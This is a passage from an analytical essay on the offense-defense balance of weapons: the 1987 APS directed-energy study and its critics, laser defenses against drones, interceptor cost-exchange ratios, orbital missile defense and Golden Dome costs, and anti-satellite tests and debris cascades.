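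- Excimer lasers use electricity to form short-lived molecules that emit pulses of ultraviolet light. Free-electron lasers send a beam of electrons through magnets that make it wiggle and emit light.
- Neutral particle beams consist of fast hydrogen atoms, which penetrate a missile and damage it from inside. An accelerator can push only charged particles, and the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam. The machine therefore accelerates hydrogen ions with an extra electron and strips that electron off at the end.
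- X-ray lasers draw their energy from a nuclear explosion, which destroys the weapon as it fires. A rocket could launch one into space when an attack began.

*APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (Lubkin, 1987) describes an independent study of these ideas commissioned by the American Physical Society. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser, led a group with access to classified information. The government office that ran the program judged about half their draft secret, and they had to rewrite it before its release in April 1987.

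The group concluded that even deciding whether beam weapons could work against missiles would take a decade or more of intensive research. *APS*, an article in The Scientist, summarized the necessary improvements as factors of 100 to 1 million or more. The table lists some of the gaps, including a later correction for the chemical laser.

| Technology | Achieved by 1987 | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
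| Hydrogen fluoride laser | 1 megawatt | 20 megawatts | 20 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 100 megajoules per pulse | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser at 1 micrometer | 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Electron beam guided through air | 95 meters | more than 1,000 kilometers | over 10,000 times |

### Canavan's criticisms

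Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thought the APS study was far too pessimistic. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated ten technical issues in turn in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*.

Canavan was right about chemical lasers. The study's summary put the highest power achieved by then at just over 200 kilowatts, a factor of 100 below what a weapon would need, although the main text reported more than a megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel attributed the discrepancy to changes in the classification rules and corrected the shortfall to a factor of 20. They added that the design that had reached a megawatt could not be made much more powerful, so a weapon would need a new design.

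The dispute over excimer lasers was about the size of the spot the beam would make on its target. Canavan assumed a radius of 10 centimeters and a lethal fluence of 5 kilojoules per square centimeter, or about 1.6 megajoules on the target. With three quarters of the light lost on the way, the laser would have to produce about 6 megajoules, while the study's figure was 100. Bloembergen and Patel replied that a beam sent up through the air and around several orbiting mirrors would make a spot 30 centimeters to a meter in radius, which would take at least 25 megajoules. The energy rises with the square of the radius, so a spot four times as wide as Canavan's accounts for the entire 16-fold difference between 6 and 100 megajoules.

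Canavan's and the study's power figures for free-electron lasers were for different systems. Canavan calculated from the formula for fluence that a 4-megawatt visible-light laser in orbit with a 4-meter mirror could match a 20-megawatt infrared laser with a 10-meter mirror. The study's requirement of a gigawatt was for a single laser on the ground that would engage every missile by way of mirrors in space.

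They also disagreed about what the Soviet Union could do in response. Bloembergen and Patel estimated that coating a whole missile at one gram per square centimeter would add about 3 tonnes and leave room for 60–70% of its warheads. Canavan assumed a coating twice as heavy and arrived at 30–50%. Canavan and the physicist Lowell Wood argued, in testimony reprinted in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), that spinning the missiles would require a laser only two to three times as bright and would force the Soviet Union into a costly redesign. They also complained that all the study's errors made defense look harder than it was.

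None of these disputes was about the laws of physics. Bloembergen and Patel wrote that both sides accepted the same equations and differed over the values to put into them. Petras Avizonis, another member of the study group, told a newspaper that there was "no basic science that said you cannot do it."

Avizonis's remark fits most of the gaps in the table. Laser power, pulse energy and the number of actuators are engineering problems, which a technologically mature civilization would have solved. Other obstacles are physical limits that better engineering cannot remove, though a designer can avoid some of them by choosing another wavelength or attacking the missile higher up. Below about 120 kilometers, collisions with air strip the electrons from a neutral particle beam, and the Earth's magnetic field then scatters it. Bloembergen and colleagues put the corresponding limit for X-ray lasers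 at about 80 kilometers.

Closing the engineering gaps took much longer than enthusiasts expected. Welch and Hermann (2007), in *Directed Energy Weapons*, reported to the US Department of Defense that years of investment had produced no operational high-energy laser. Chemical lasers had reached megawatt power but were so large that they needed a Boeing 747 or a fixed site. Solid-state lasers, which are smaller and run on electricity, were expected to remain 10 to 100 times weaker. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force had canceled a short-range missile partly because it expected fighter aircraft to carry lasers soon.

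### Lasers against drones and rockets

Today's laser weapons are solid-state and have much easier targets. Israel's Iron Beam, built by Rafael, has a power of about 100 kilowatts. It tracks a target with a thermal imager and uses adaptive optics to keep the beam focused, according to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026). Zomer's *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (2026) gives its range as up to about 10 kilometers and the expected cost of each interception as a few shekels, or about a dollar.

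A weaker laser is enough against drones, as the formula for fluence shows. With a mirror half a meter wide and a wavelength of one micrometer, a 100-kilowatt beam in perfectly clear air would make a spot 2.4 centimeters in radius at 10 kilometers. It would deliver about 4.5 kilowatts per square centimeter, more than the megawatt laser in the earlier example delivers at 1,000 kilometers. Drones have thin skins, and they fly slowly enough for the beam to stay on one spot for several seconds. Fog, cloud and dust can still stop the beam.

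According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, Israeli lasers shot down around 40 Hezbollah drones in autumn 2024. But Israel made little use of its Iron Beam laser in the war with Iran in early 2026, and its air force explained that it would need 14 batteries for a significant effect. In July 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) described a test that combined the laser with interceptor missiles against large swarms. In August, Zomer reported that the army had received only one system, which was still not operational. By November, Israel was building more.

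Israel needs many batteries partly because a laser can attack only one target at a time. A laser with a range of 10 kilometers that spends five seconds on each target could stop about 40 drones approaching together at 50 meters per second, 13 at 150 meters per second, or 4 rockets at 500 meters per second. Haze that halved the range would also halve these numbers. Still, in December 2026 the Israeli institute INSS relayed a report, in *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?*, that a Ukrainian-made laser had for the first time shot down one of Russia's faster, jet-powered drones.

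Britain's DragonFire, a laser of about 50 kilowatts, shows that a weapon can be expensive even when each shot costs little. The British government puts the cost of a shot at about £10. *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA’s drone-frying lasers by 2027* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reported a $414 million contract in November 2025. A year later, Kommersant's *Британия вдвое сократила заказ на лазерное оружие для ВМС* (2026) relayed reports that a budget shortage had cut the order from four systems to two and delayed service until at least 2028. At the original price of roughly $100 million per system, a laser would have to shoot down about 2,000 targets to pay for itself if each shot replaced a $50,000 missile.

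The United States has tested similar weapons, including HELIOS, a naval laser of about 60 kilowatts that the destroyer Preble fired at a drone in 2024. Ballistic missiles remain much harder to stop. The Jerusalem Post cites projections that lasers able to stop them are five to ten years away or more, and may have to operate from aircraft or space.

### Mirrors large enough to reach another galaxy

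At technological maturity, a beam weapon could have the power of one star or many. The width of its mirror would then determine how far the beam could reach. The table shows the mirror width needed for green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers.

| Distance | Radius of the spot | Width of the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kilometers | 12 centimeters | 5 meters |
| Earth to the Sun | 100 meters | 900 meters |
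| 1 light-year | 500 meters | 11,500 kilometers |
| 2.5 million light-years | 300 kilometers | 48 million kilometers |
| 2.5 million light-years | 500 meters | 29 billion kilometers |

Millidge imagines an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy who focuses beams on regions a few hundred kilometers in radius in the Milky Way, and suggests that mirrors thousands of kilometers wide would be enough. They would not. Andromeda is about 2.4 × 10²² meters away, so a spot 300 kilometers in radius requires

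D = 1.22λL / r = 1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷ m) × (2.4 × 10²² m) / (3 × 10⁵ m) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ m

This is a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and about 10,000 times as wide as a 5,000-kilometer mirror.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out the mistake but overcorrects. It gives the necessary mirror width as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters in one place and as 100 to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance in another. Mirrors that wide could focus the beam to a radius between 14 meters and one kilometer, much tighter than Millidge's attacker needs.

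The smaller mirrors would still be dangerous. A 5,000-kilometer mirror would make a spot with about four times the Sun's radius, and the Earth would intercept only about a 200,000th of the light. But if the attacker combined beams with a total power of 10³⁵ watts, as Millidge assumes, the Earth would receive energy equal to its gravitational binding energy in about nine minutes. Tighter focus matters more when the attacker has less power or wants to hit many targets quickly.

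A mature civilization could probably build the larger mirror as a swarm of small ones. Gaps between them would waste power. If the mirrors filled only a tenth of the area, only about a tenth of the light would reach the central spot. Filling the whole area at one kilogram per square meter would take about a fortieth of the Moon's mass. For the mirrors to act as one, their relative positions would also have to be controlled to about 50 nanometers. That is one part in 10¹⁸ of the full width, similar to the precision of the best atomic clocks. Known physics does not forbid this, but nobody has done anything like it over such a distance.

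The anonymous critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not synchronize during a battle, because signals between them would take too long. But only mirrors around the same star have to be precisely synchronized with each other, and light crosses a swarm of this width in less than three minutes. Beams from different stars just have to reach the same place at the same time, which the attacker can schedule in advance.

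### Whether beams favor attack or defense

A laser that can shoot down missiles can also shoot at the other side's lasers. For defenses in orbit, this helps the attacker. Bloembergen and colleagues noted that a laser too weak to destroy missiles may still threaten the satellites that guard against them. Satellites are easier targets because they follow known orbits for years, while a missile burns its engines for a few minutes at most. Their sensors and mirrors are also easier to damage than a missile's skin. A mirror coating designed for one wavelength may fail at a much lower intensity if the enemy uses another.

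Near the ground, the defender has the advantage. Its laser can be heavy and draw power from the grid, whereas a drone or rocket has to carry any shielding it uses. In clear air, the beam's intensity at the target also increases 100-fold as the target approaches from 10 kilometers to one. Cloud and haze reduce this advantage, but they also protect the defender's laser from beams fired from space.

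When two rivals have equally powerful lasers in space within range of each other, the side that fires first may burn the other's mirrors before the other side can fire back. Keeping some lasers hidden or out of range would reduce this advantage, because the side attacked could still use them to strike back.

A laser cannot intercept another laser's light. A defender can shoot at a projectile as it approaches, and the targeting lag shrinks as the projectile gets closer. The defender can respond to a beam only by shielding the target, moving it or destroying the source. A planet surrounded by powerful lasers might therefore stop every projectile and still have no defense against a beam from a distant star.

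## What it costs to intercept missiles and drones

An attacker may be able to launch more missiles and drones than the defender can afford to intercept, even if the defender's interceptors can hit them.

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping one more weapon divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. If stopping a $2 million missile takes $8 million in interceptors, the ratio is 4. A cost-exchange ratio above 1 favors the attacker, while an offense-defense balance above 1 favors the defender. If the attacker keeps firing until the defender runs out of interceptors, the balance is the inverse of the ratio. At a ratio of 4, the attacker has to spend only a quarter as much as the defender, so the balance is 0.25.

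In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this comparison a test for missile defense. He argued that a defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and that, leaving aside what either side had already spent, adding to the defense had to cost less than adding the missiles it would meet. Otherwise the other side could cancel out each improvement by building more missiles.

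### Misses and decoys

Interceptors sometimes miss, so defenders often fire more than one at each target. If each shot has an independent probability p of hitting, the chance that a weapon survives n shots is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an interceptor costs $4 million and hits 80% of the time. Firing two at once at a $2 million missile costs $8 million and leaves a 4% chance that the missile gets through. If the defender has time to see whether the first shot hit before firing the second, it needs only 1.2 interceptors per missile on average. This lowers the defender's cost from 4 times the price of the missile to 2.4 times, with the same chance that the missile gets through. Extra shots help much less if the misses have a common cause, such as a software fault in every interceptor.

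Decoys can make the ratio much worse for the defender. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path. If the missile releases nine decoys that cost $50,000 each and look just like the warhead, the defender has to engage ten objects and spend $80 million against the attacker's $2.45 million, a ratio of 33. Sensors that could rule out eight of the nine decoys would lower the ratio to 6.5.

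The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for hitting warheads in space. In *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), two physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also build decoys. They say that decades of work have not solved the problem of telling warheads from decoys, and that moving the interceptors into orbit would not help.

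### When a losing ratio is worth accepting

Firing can make sense even at a ratio well above 1. If the $2 million missile would do $50 million of damage, spending $8 million for a 96% chance of stopping it prevents $48 million of damage on average. The defender can also ignore weapons headed for empty fields, as Israel's Iron Dome does with rockets. If only a third of the rockets threaten anything valuable, the defender's cost per rocket launched falls by two thirds. But even a rich defender may run out of interceptors if the attack goes on long enough.

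Defense against nuclear weapons has much less room for error. With 4% leakage per missile, at least one missile gets through about a third of the time in an attack by ten, and 98% of the time in an attack by 100. For a 90% chance of stopping every missile, the defender would need three shots at each of ten missiles, or five at each of 100. That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that misses are independent.

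*Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) points out that a nuclear warhead can be up to a million times as powerful as the conventional warheads Israel's defenses have faced. A defense that lets a fifth of warheads through may therefore be valuable against conventional missiles but fail to protect cities from nuclear ones.

### Interception from orbit

A defender can avoid most decoys by destroying a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and their bright exhaust makes it easy to find. But the boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, and an interceptor on the ground may be too far away. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that no usable site on land or at sea would let an interceptor with a speed of 5 kilometers per second protect Boston from a solid-fuel missile launched from northwestern North Korea. Interceptors in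 orbit can pass directly over the launch site.

An interceptor has very little time to hit a missile while its motors are burning. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect it reliably, because clouds can hide it at first, and another 15 seconds to estimate its path. The interceptor has to hit it by about 165 seconds after launch, before it gains enough speed to reach its target. That leaves 120 seconds of flight if the system fires automatically, or 90 seconds if commanders take 30 seconds to decide.

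An interceptor that accelerates at a rate a to a top speed v can move away from its place in orbit by about

r = v(t_hit − t_fire) − v²/2a

The American Physical Society assumed that an interceptor in orbit has a top speed of 4 kilometers per second and accelerates at ten times gravity. It can then reach a missile about 400 kilometers away if it is fired immediately, or 280 kilometers away if time is allowed for deciding whether to fire. Each interceptor circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and cannot wait above a launch site. Interceptors that orbit between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south are therefore spread over about 400 million square kilometers, and on average only one in 800 is within reach of a given launch, or one in 1,600 if decision time is allowed.

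An average of one is not enough, because there would be gaps. To make sure that at least one interceptor is always within reach, their circles of coverage have to overlap, which roughly doubles the number. The American Physical Society's estimates are:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile (289-second burn) | 400 | 500 |
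| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel missile (170-second burn) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors the defender needs rises in proportion to the size of the attack because each missile requires its own interceptor within reach. New interceptors move into place after about 200 seconds, so the attacker gains most by launching many missiles at once from a small area.

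These figures leave out cities in the northern United States, which a missile can reach with a shorter burn. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, later estimated in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) that protecting the whole continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten, if the defense had 30 seconds to decide. He assumed that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures.

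### Failing Nitze's test

The American Physical Society estimated that each additional liquid-fuel missile costs the attacker about $20 million and forces the defender to spend about 1,000 times as much. That estimate uses old prices for space hardware. For each additional missile, the defender needs about 550 more interceptors, which have a mass of 330 tonnes with their supporting equipment. These would cost about $1 billion at roughly $3 million per tonne for hardware and launch, the price the study gives for Starlink communications satellites. The defender would still spend 50 times as much as the attacker, or more than 300 times as much for a solid-fuel missile.

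In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that a constellation of orbital interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles would pass Nitze's test. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces much of the difference to their assumption that interceptors would have 600 seconds to attack the Soviet Union's largest missile. The missile's engines burned for only about 250 seconds. The 600 seconds included the time it took to release its ten warheads, so by the time an interceptor arrived near the end, the missile would already have released nine of them.

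The number of interceptors needed varies roughly with the inverse square of the time they have to reach the target. If they fire 30 seconds after the target launches, cutting the time between its launch and the last chance to intercept it from 600 to 250 seconds multiplies the number needed by almost seven.

Stein and colleagues also show how much the price depends on the defender's goal. They estimate that about $4 billion could buy a constellation to attack Russia's new Sarmat missiles at any time up to 100 seconds after their engines stop. But most of the warheads would already have separated and would get through.

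### Deciding sooner

Decision time also affects the mass of each interceptor, because a longer decision leaves less time to reach the missile. The rocket must then fly faster, and its required mass grows exponentially with its delta-v. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) analyzed a proposal by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for about 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each. He found that the part of the interceptor that steers into the missile would have a mass of 95 kilograms with its fuel, not counting the rocket that carries it there.

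If the satellites were spread evenly along their orbits, each would have to reach missiles about 510 kilometers away. With no decision time, this takes a delta-v of 4.4 kilometers per second and a satellite of 855 kilograms. With 30 seconds to decide, it takes 6.6 kilometers per second and 2,490 kilograms. A computer that could safely decide at once would save about two thirds of the satellite's mass.

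Wright doubts that firing so early would work well. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 kilometers, so the system can tell little about its type or destination. The interceptor would need extra fuel to correct its course later, and the system might waste an interceptor on a harmless rocket.

Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), who were both members of the American Physical Society's study group, are more optimistic in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*. They propose launching interceptors as soon as the system identifies a threat, before it has determined the missile's exact path. The interceptors would have adjustable-thrust motors and would keep correcting their aim as tracking data arrived. In simulations, this increased each interceptor's reach. By the formula above, firing after 30 seconds instead of 75 would cut the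 number of interceptors by about 60%. But the paper leaves the problem of detecting launches early and reliably for later work.

The attacker can also leave the defender less time by using missiles that burn out faster. Wright cites US Defense Department studies which found that long-range missiles could burn out in less than a minute. Suppose the burn lasted 60 seconds, the defender fired after 30 seconds, and the interceptor had to hit the missile five seconds before burnout. An interceptor accelerating at ten times gravity could move about 30 kilometers in the 25 seconds available. It would still be far above the missile, however good its software was.

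### The price of Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Trump said it would be close to 100% effective and would take about three years and $175 billion to build, according to *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025). Todd Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that it could cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years, depending on what it had to stop, according to a news report reposted by the Association of Air Force Missileers.

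The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first re-estimated the cost of older plans for orbital interceptors using lower launch prices. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that this cut the 20-year cost from $264 billion to $161 billion for the cheapest plan and from $831 billion to $542 billion for the most expensive.

A year later, CBO estimated that a system broadly consistent with Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the plan includes 7,800 orbital interceptors, enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles. Air drag brings satellites down from such low orbits in about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 interceptors over two decades, at $22 million each. Even free launches would reduce the cost by less than 5%.

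The constellation is much smaller than Lamb's 40,000, partly because of different assumptions about timing. Stein and colleagues infer that a recent CBO report assumed interceptors could fire about 15 seconds after a missile launch, which would leave almost no time for a decision. A much larger attack would require far more interceptors, according to American Enterprise Institute work cited in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026). The table compares three estimates for boost-phase interception.

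| Attack | Interceptors in orbit | Cost | Cost per attacking missile | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, two shots each | 7,800 | $743 billion over 20 years | $74 billion | TWZ |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 40,000 | about $1 trillion to build and launch once | $100 billion | Lamb and Grego |
| 250 missiles | 249,500 | over $6 trillion over 20 years | over $24 billion | Taxpayers for Common Sense |

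The Pentagon disputes CBO's estimate. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, put the program's cost at $185 billion over ten years. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate* reports that he thought CBO's assumed interceptor prices did not meet the program's targets and was pressing companies for cheaper designs. Defense One (2026) reports that he also told lawmakers the Pentagon would not produce orbital boost-phase interceptors if they were unaffordable. Without them, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion.

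In September 2026, Guetlein said Golden Dome would prioritize attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage due by 2028, which would mainly connect existing defenses, and a second due by 2035. Flight tests of orbital interceptors are to begin in 2027. In November, Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) reported that a Republican-led Senate committee had proposed cutting the program's funding.

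### Missiles fired at Israel

Missile defenses have done better against conventional attacks. Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 200 that October. Lamb and Grego estimate that Israel, the United States and their allies, who had warning and time to prepare, intercepted 70–80% of them.

In June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel in 12 days. Israel reported intercepting about 86% of the missiles, but those that got through killed about 30 people and damaged a hospital, an oil refinery and many apartment buildings.

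The cost-exchange ratio for these attacks is hard to estimate exactly because Iran does not publish its missile prices and the defenders used several kinds of interceptor. Stein and colleagues report that the SM-3 Block IIA, one of the most advanced American interceptors, costs $27–30 million. Firing one at a $5 million missile would cost the defender about five to six times what the missile cost the attacker.

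Even a defender with enough money can run short of interceptors if factories can't make them fast enough. During the 12 days, American forces fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, at about $13 million each. The United States had been buying only about a dozen a year. Larger factories could fix such a shortage, but that would take years.

### Cheap drones and cheaper interceptors

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), written before Russia's large drone campaign, concluded that drones above 600 kilograms do not give the attacker an advantage against modern air defenses. Radar operators can adjust their filters to show slow aircraft, and radars on masts, hills or planes can detect low-flying ones from farther away. The paper also criticized forecasts that assume drones will improve while air defenses stay the same.

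The long-range drones Russia uses against Ukraine are lighter, at about 200 kilograms, and their numbers are a bigger problem than detecting them. Most estimates of their cost are between $20,000 and $50,000 each. An interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 drone. Ukraine therefore tries to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles and uses guns, electronic jamming and cheaper missiles against drones. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys, and Ukraine reported stopping 747 of them.

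In 2025 Ukraine also began to use large numbers of interceptor drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into the attacking drone. Many cost a few thousand dollars. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a $35,000 drone costs $6,000 on average, a defender-to-attacker cost ratio of 0.17. The ratio for the same attacking drone can be above 100 or well below 1, depending on what the defender uses against it.

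This ratio leaves out radars, crews and interceptors in the wrong place. Suppose a border 1,000 kilometers long has 50 launch sites, each covering 20 kilometers. If 500 drones come through at one point and half the interceptors miss, that site needs about 1,000 interceptors. Keeping 1,000 at every site would cost $150 million, while the 500 drones cost $17.5 million. The ratio for preparing for a single massed attack is then almost 9, although the unused interceptors remain available for the next one.

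Good tracking can reduce this problem, because a drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometers. The defender can use that time to move interceptors toward the attack. Russia can respond with faster, jet-powered drones, which leave less time and are harder for small interceptors to catch but cost more to build.

### Which advantages would last

Some of the defender's advantage against drones is physical. The attacking drone has to carry its fuel and explosives to the target, while the interceptor flies a short distance and needs only to hit the drone. A 200-kilogram drone that flies 1,000 kilometers uses hundreds of times as much energy as a 4-kilogram interceptor that flies 15 kilometers. Better manufacturing would make both cheaper but wouldn't remove that difference in energy.

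Physics favors the attacker in boost-phase missile defense, at least if the defender relies on orbiting rockets. The number of interceptors required depends on the missile's burn time, the interceptors' reach and the size of the Earth, so cheaper production does not reduce it. The 3,600 interceptors needed against one solid-fuel missile would have a total mass of about 2,200 tonnes. Putting them in orbit gives them about 2,700 times as much energy as a missile gives a one-tonne payload. Even if energy were the only resource either side needed, the attacker would have a large advantage.

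Better engineering could still shrink the interceptors. The energy ratio would fall to 1 if each interceptor had a mass of about 220 grams, including its motor, fuel, sensor and supporting equipment. An interceptor that small could do serious damage at a closing speed of 10 kilometers per second, and known physics does not clearly rule out building one. But the attacker could also use lighter warheads or launch cheap decoy rockets.

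A technologically mature defender could replace the rockets with lasers, whose light crosses 2,000 kilometers in less than a hundredth of a second. About 30 lasers with that range would keep an average of one within reach of a launch, and perhaps 60 would leave no gaps. Each laser could also attack several missiles in turn. At five seconds per missile, it could destroy 18 in the 90 seconds available against today's solid-fuel missiles, but only about five if the missiles burned out in a minute.

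## Satellites, anti-satellite weapons and debris

Lasers and interceptors in orbit are targets, as are the satellites that armies use for warning, communication and navigation. Military writers often call low Earth orbit (altitudes up to about 2,000 kilometers) offense-dominant, which is true if the attacker wants to destroy one satellite, but the balance is different for other aims.

### Why a single satellite is easy to destroy

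A satellite 550 kilometers up moves at about 7.6 kilometers per second and circles the Earth every 96 minutes. An attacker can predict when it will pass overhead unless it fires its engines.

A satellite's speed makes any collision violent. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated that objects on randomly oriented orbits at this altitude meet at about 10 kilometers per second on average. One kilogram moving that fast carries as much energy as about 12 kilograms of TNT. Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, use the rule that an object at this speed will shatter a satellite if it has more than 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass, which is 600 grams for a 750-kilogram satellite.

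Most of this energy comes from the satellite's own motion, so the attacker only has to lift a missile to the satellite's altitude and let the satellite run into it. Lifting a kilogram to 550 kilometers takes at least 5 million joules, about a tenth of the collision energy, while putting it into orbit there takes about 34 million. Lifting a 20-kilogram interceptor therefore takes at least 100 million joules, and putting a 750-kilogram satellite into orbit takes about 250 times as much.

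Armor that could stop such an interceptor would be far too heavy to launch. Dodging is also difficult. Tilting the orbit by 10 degrees takes a delta-v of about 1.3 kilometers per second, and ordinary thrusters would burn more than a third of the satellite's starting mass as propellant to achieve it. A delta-v of 1 meter per second takes little propellant, but it shifts the satellite by only about 600 meters in ten minutes, and the missile can steer too. Random movement, which protects distant habitats, helps little here because light from the satellite reaches the attacker within thousandths of a second.

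Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, writes that a satellite may be useless once it leaves its orbit, so an attacker can achieve its aim with a threat alone. Many military satellites take nearly a decade to design and stay in orbit for 10 to 15 years, so an anti-satellite weapon is usually newer than its target.

### Destructive tests

The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed at least one of their own satellites with a missile. In a 1985 American test, a 16-kilogram projectile hit an 850-kilogram satellite at 7 kilometers per second, 525 kilometers up. The collision produced 285 tracked fragments, all of which fell back into the atmosphere within about 15 years. The table lists the later tests.

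| Year | Country | Satellite | Altitude | Fragments | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C | 860 km | about 3,500 | decades to centuries for many |
| 2008 | United States | USA-193 | about 250 km | about 170 | less than two years |
| 2019 | India | Microsat-R | 274 km | about 400 | months to a few years |
| 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408 | 485 km | more than 1,500 | years for most |

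The Indian count comes from Orbital Radar, a satellite-tracking website, and is less certain than the others. The Secure World Foundation (2026), which studies space security, counted 6,904 tracked pieces of debris from all anti-satellite tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

Altitude matters so much because the air gets thinner with height. For a circular orbit of radius a, drag lowers the orbit at a rate of

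da/dt = aρC_D V (A/m)

where ρ is the density of the air, V the orbital speed, A/m the fragment's area divided by its mass, and C_D a drag coefficient of about 2.2. With average solar activity, a typical fragment sinks about 3 kilometers a day at 274 kilometers, but only about 300 meters a year at 860 kilometers. Collisions also throw some fragments into higher orbits, where they last longer.

The tests show that several countries can hit a satellite. They are weaker evidence of how attacks would fare in war, because each country knew its own satellite's path precisely and the target was unprotected and did not maneuver. In 2008 the United States shot down a satellite with a modified missile-defense interceptor, so a country that builds such interceptors has much of what it needs to attack satellites.

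### How a collision cascade works

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA warned in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978) that collisions could create a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision produces fragments that make further collisions more likely.

If N similar objects move randomly through a volume U, the number of collisions per second is about

N²σv / 2U

where v is their relative speed and σ is the collision area, which depends on the size of both objects. Doubling the number of objects quadruples the collision rate. Drag removes objects only in proportion to their number, so above some density collisions produce fragments faster than drag can remove them.

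The threshold resembles the one for a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose operators keep I satellites in orbit by replacing any they lose. Each breakup releases N₀ fragments that are massive enough to shatter another satellite, and each fragment stays in the region for a time τ. The average number of new fragments that each one causes is then

k = N₀Iσvτ / U

If k is below 1, the fragments eventually die out or level off. If it stays above 1, they multiply without limit.

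Lewis and Kessler estimate from past collisions and ground tests that N₀ is about 112. With their values, 10,000 satellites in a layer 100 kilometers thick around an altitude of 550 kilometers would give each fragment a 0.07% chance per year of shattering a satellite. The fragment would take about 12 years to sink through the layer, so k would be about 0.94, just below the threshold. At 800 kilometers the air is about 20 times thinner, so roughly 500 satellites would be enough for a runaway.

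This cascade develops much more slowly than in films, over decades to centuries according to Thiele and colleagues. They compare a single major collision to a large oil spill, after which ships can still sail. An attacker who wants to win a war within weeks therefore cannot rely on a cascade.

### How close low orbit is to the threshold

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted about 15,800 working satellites and 47,360 tracked objects in November 2026. It also estimates that there are 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across, most of them too small to track.

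Lewis and Kessler compared the number of satellites and rocket stages in orbit in March 2025 with two thresholds. Above the lower, "unstable" threshold, debris grows until it levels off at a higher amount, while above the "runaway" threshold it never levels off. The population exceeded the unstable threshold at altitudes between 420 and 1,000 kilometers, and it was near or above the runaway threshold from 520 kilometers up.

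These results rest on the assumption that satellites never dodge. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) concluded that this had probably made the earlier study too pessimistic, because thousands of the satellites can maneuver. His model assumes that maneuvers prevent 99% of breakups, and it treats each of 16 planned or existing constellations as if nothing else were in orbit. Even so, six of the constellations could exceed the runaway threshold, and another three could exceed the unstable threshold.

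Whether a constellation crosses these thresholds depends on more than its size. A planned group of 15,000 Starlink satellites stays below both the unstable and runaway thresholds, while Eutelsat's planned constellation of 528 exceeds the unstable threshold. At 1,800 kilometers, where there is almost no drag, the runaway threshold for one proposed design is less than one satellite.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) questions whether there is a fixed threshold for runaway collisions. In its mathematical model, random variation in the number of collisions can start a runaway chain, so regulators would have to consider unlucky sequences of collisions as well as the average number.

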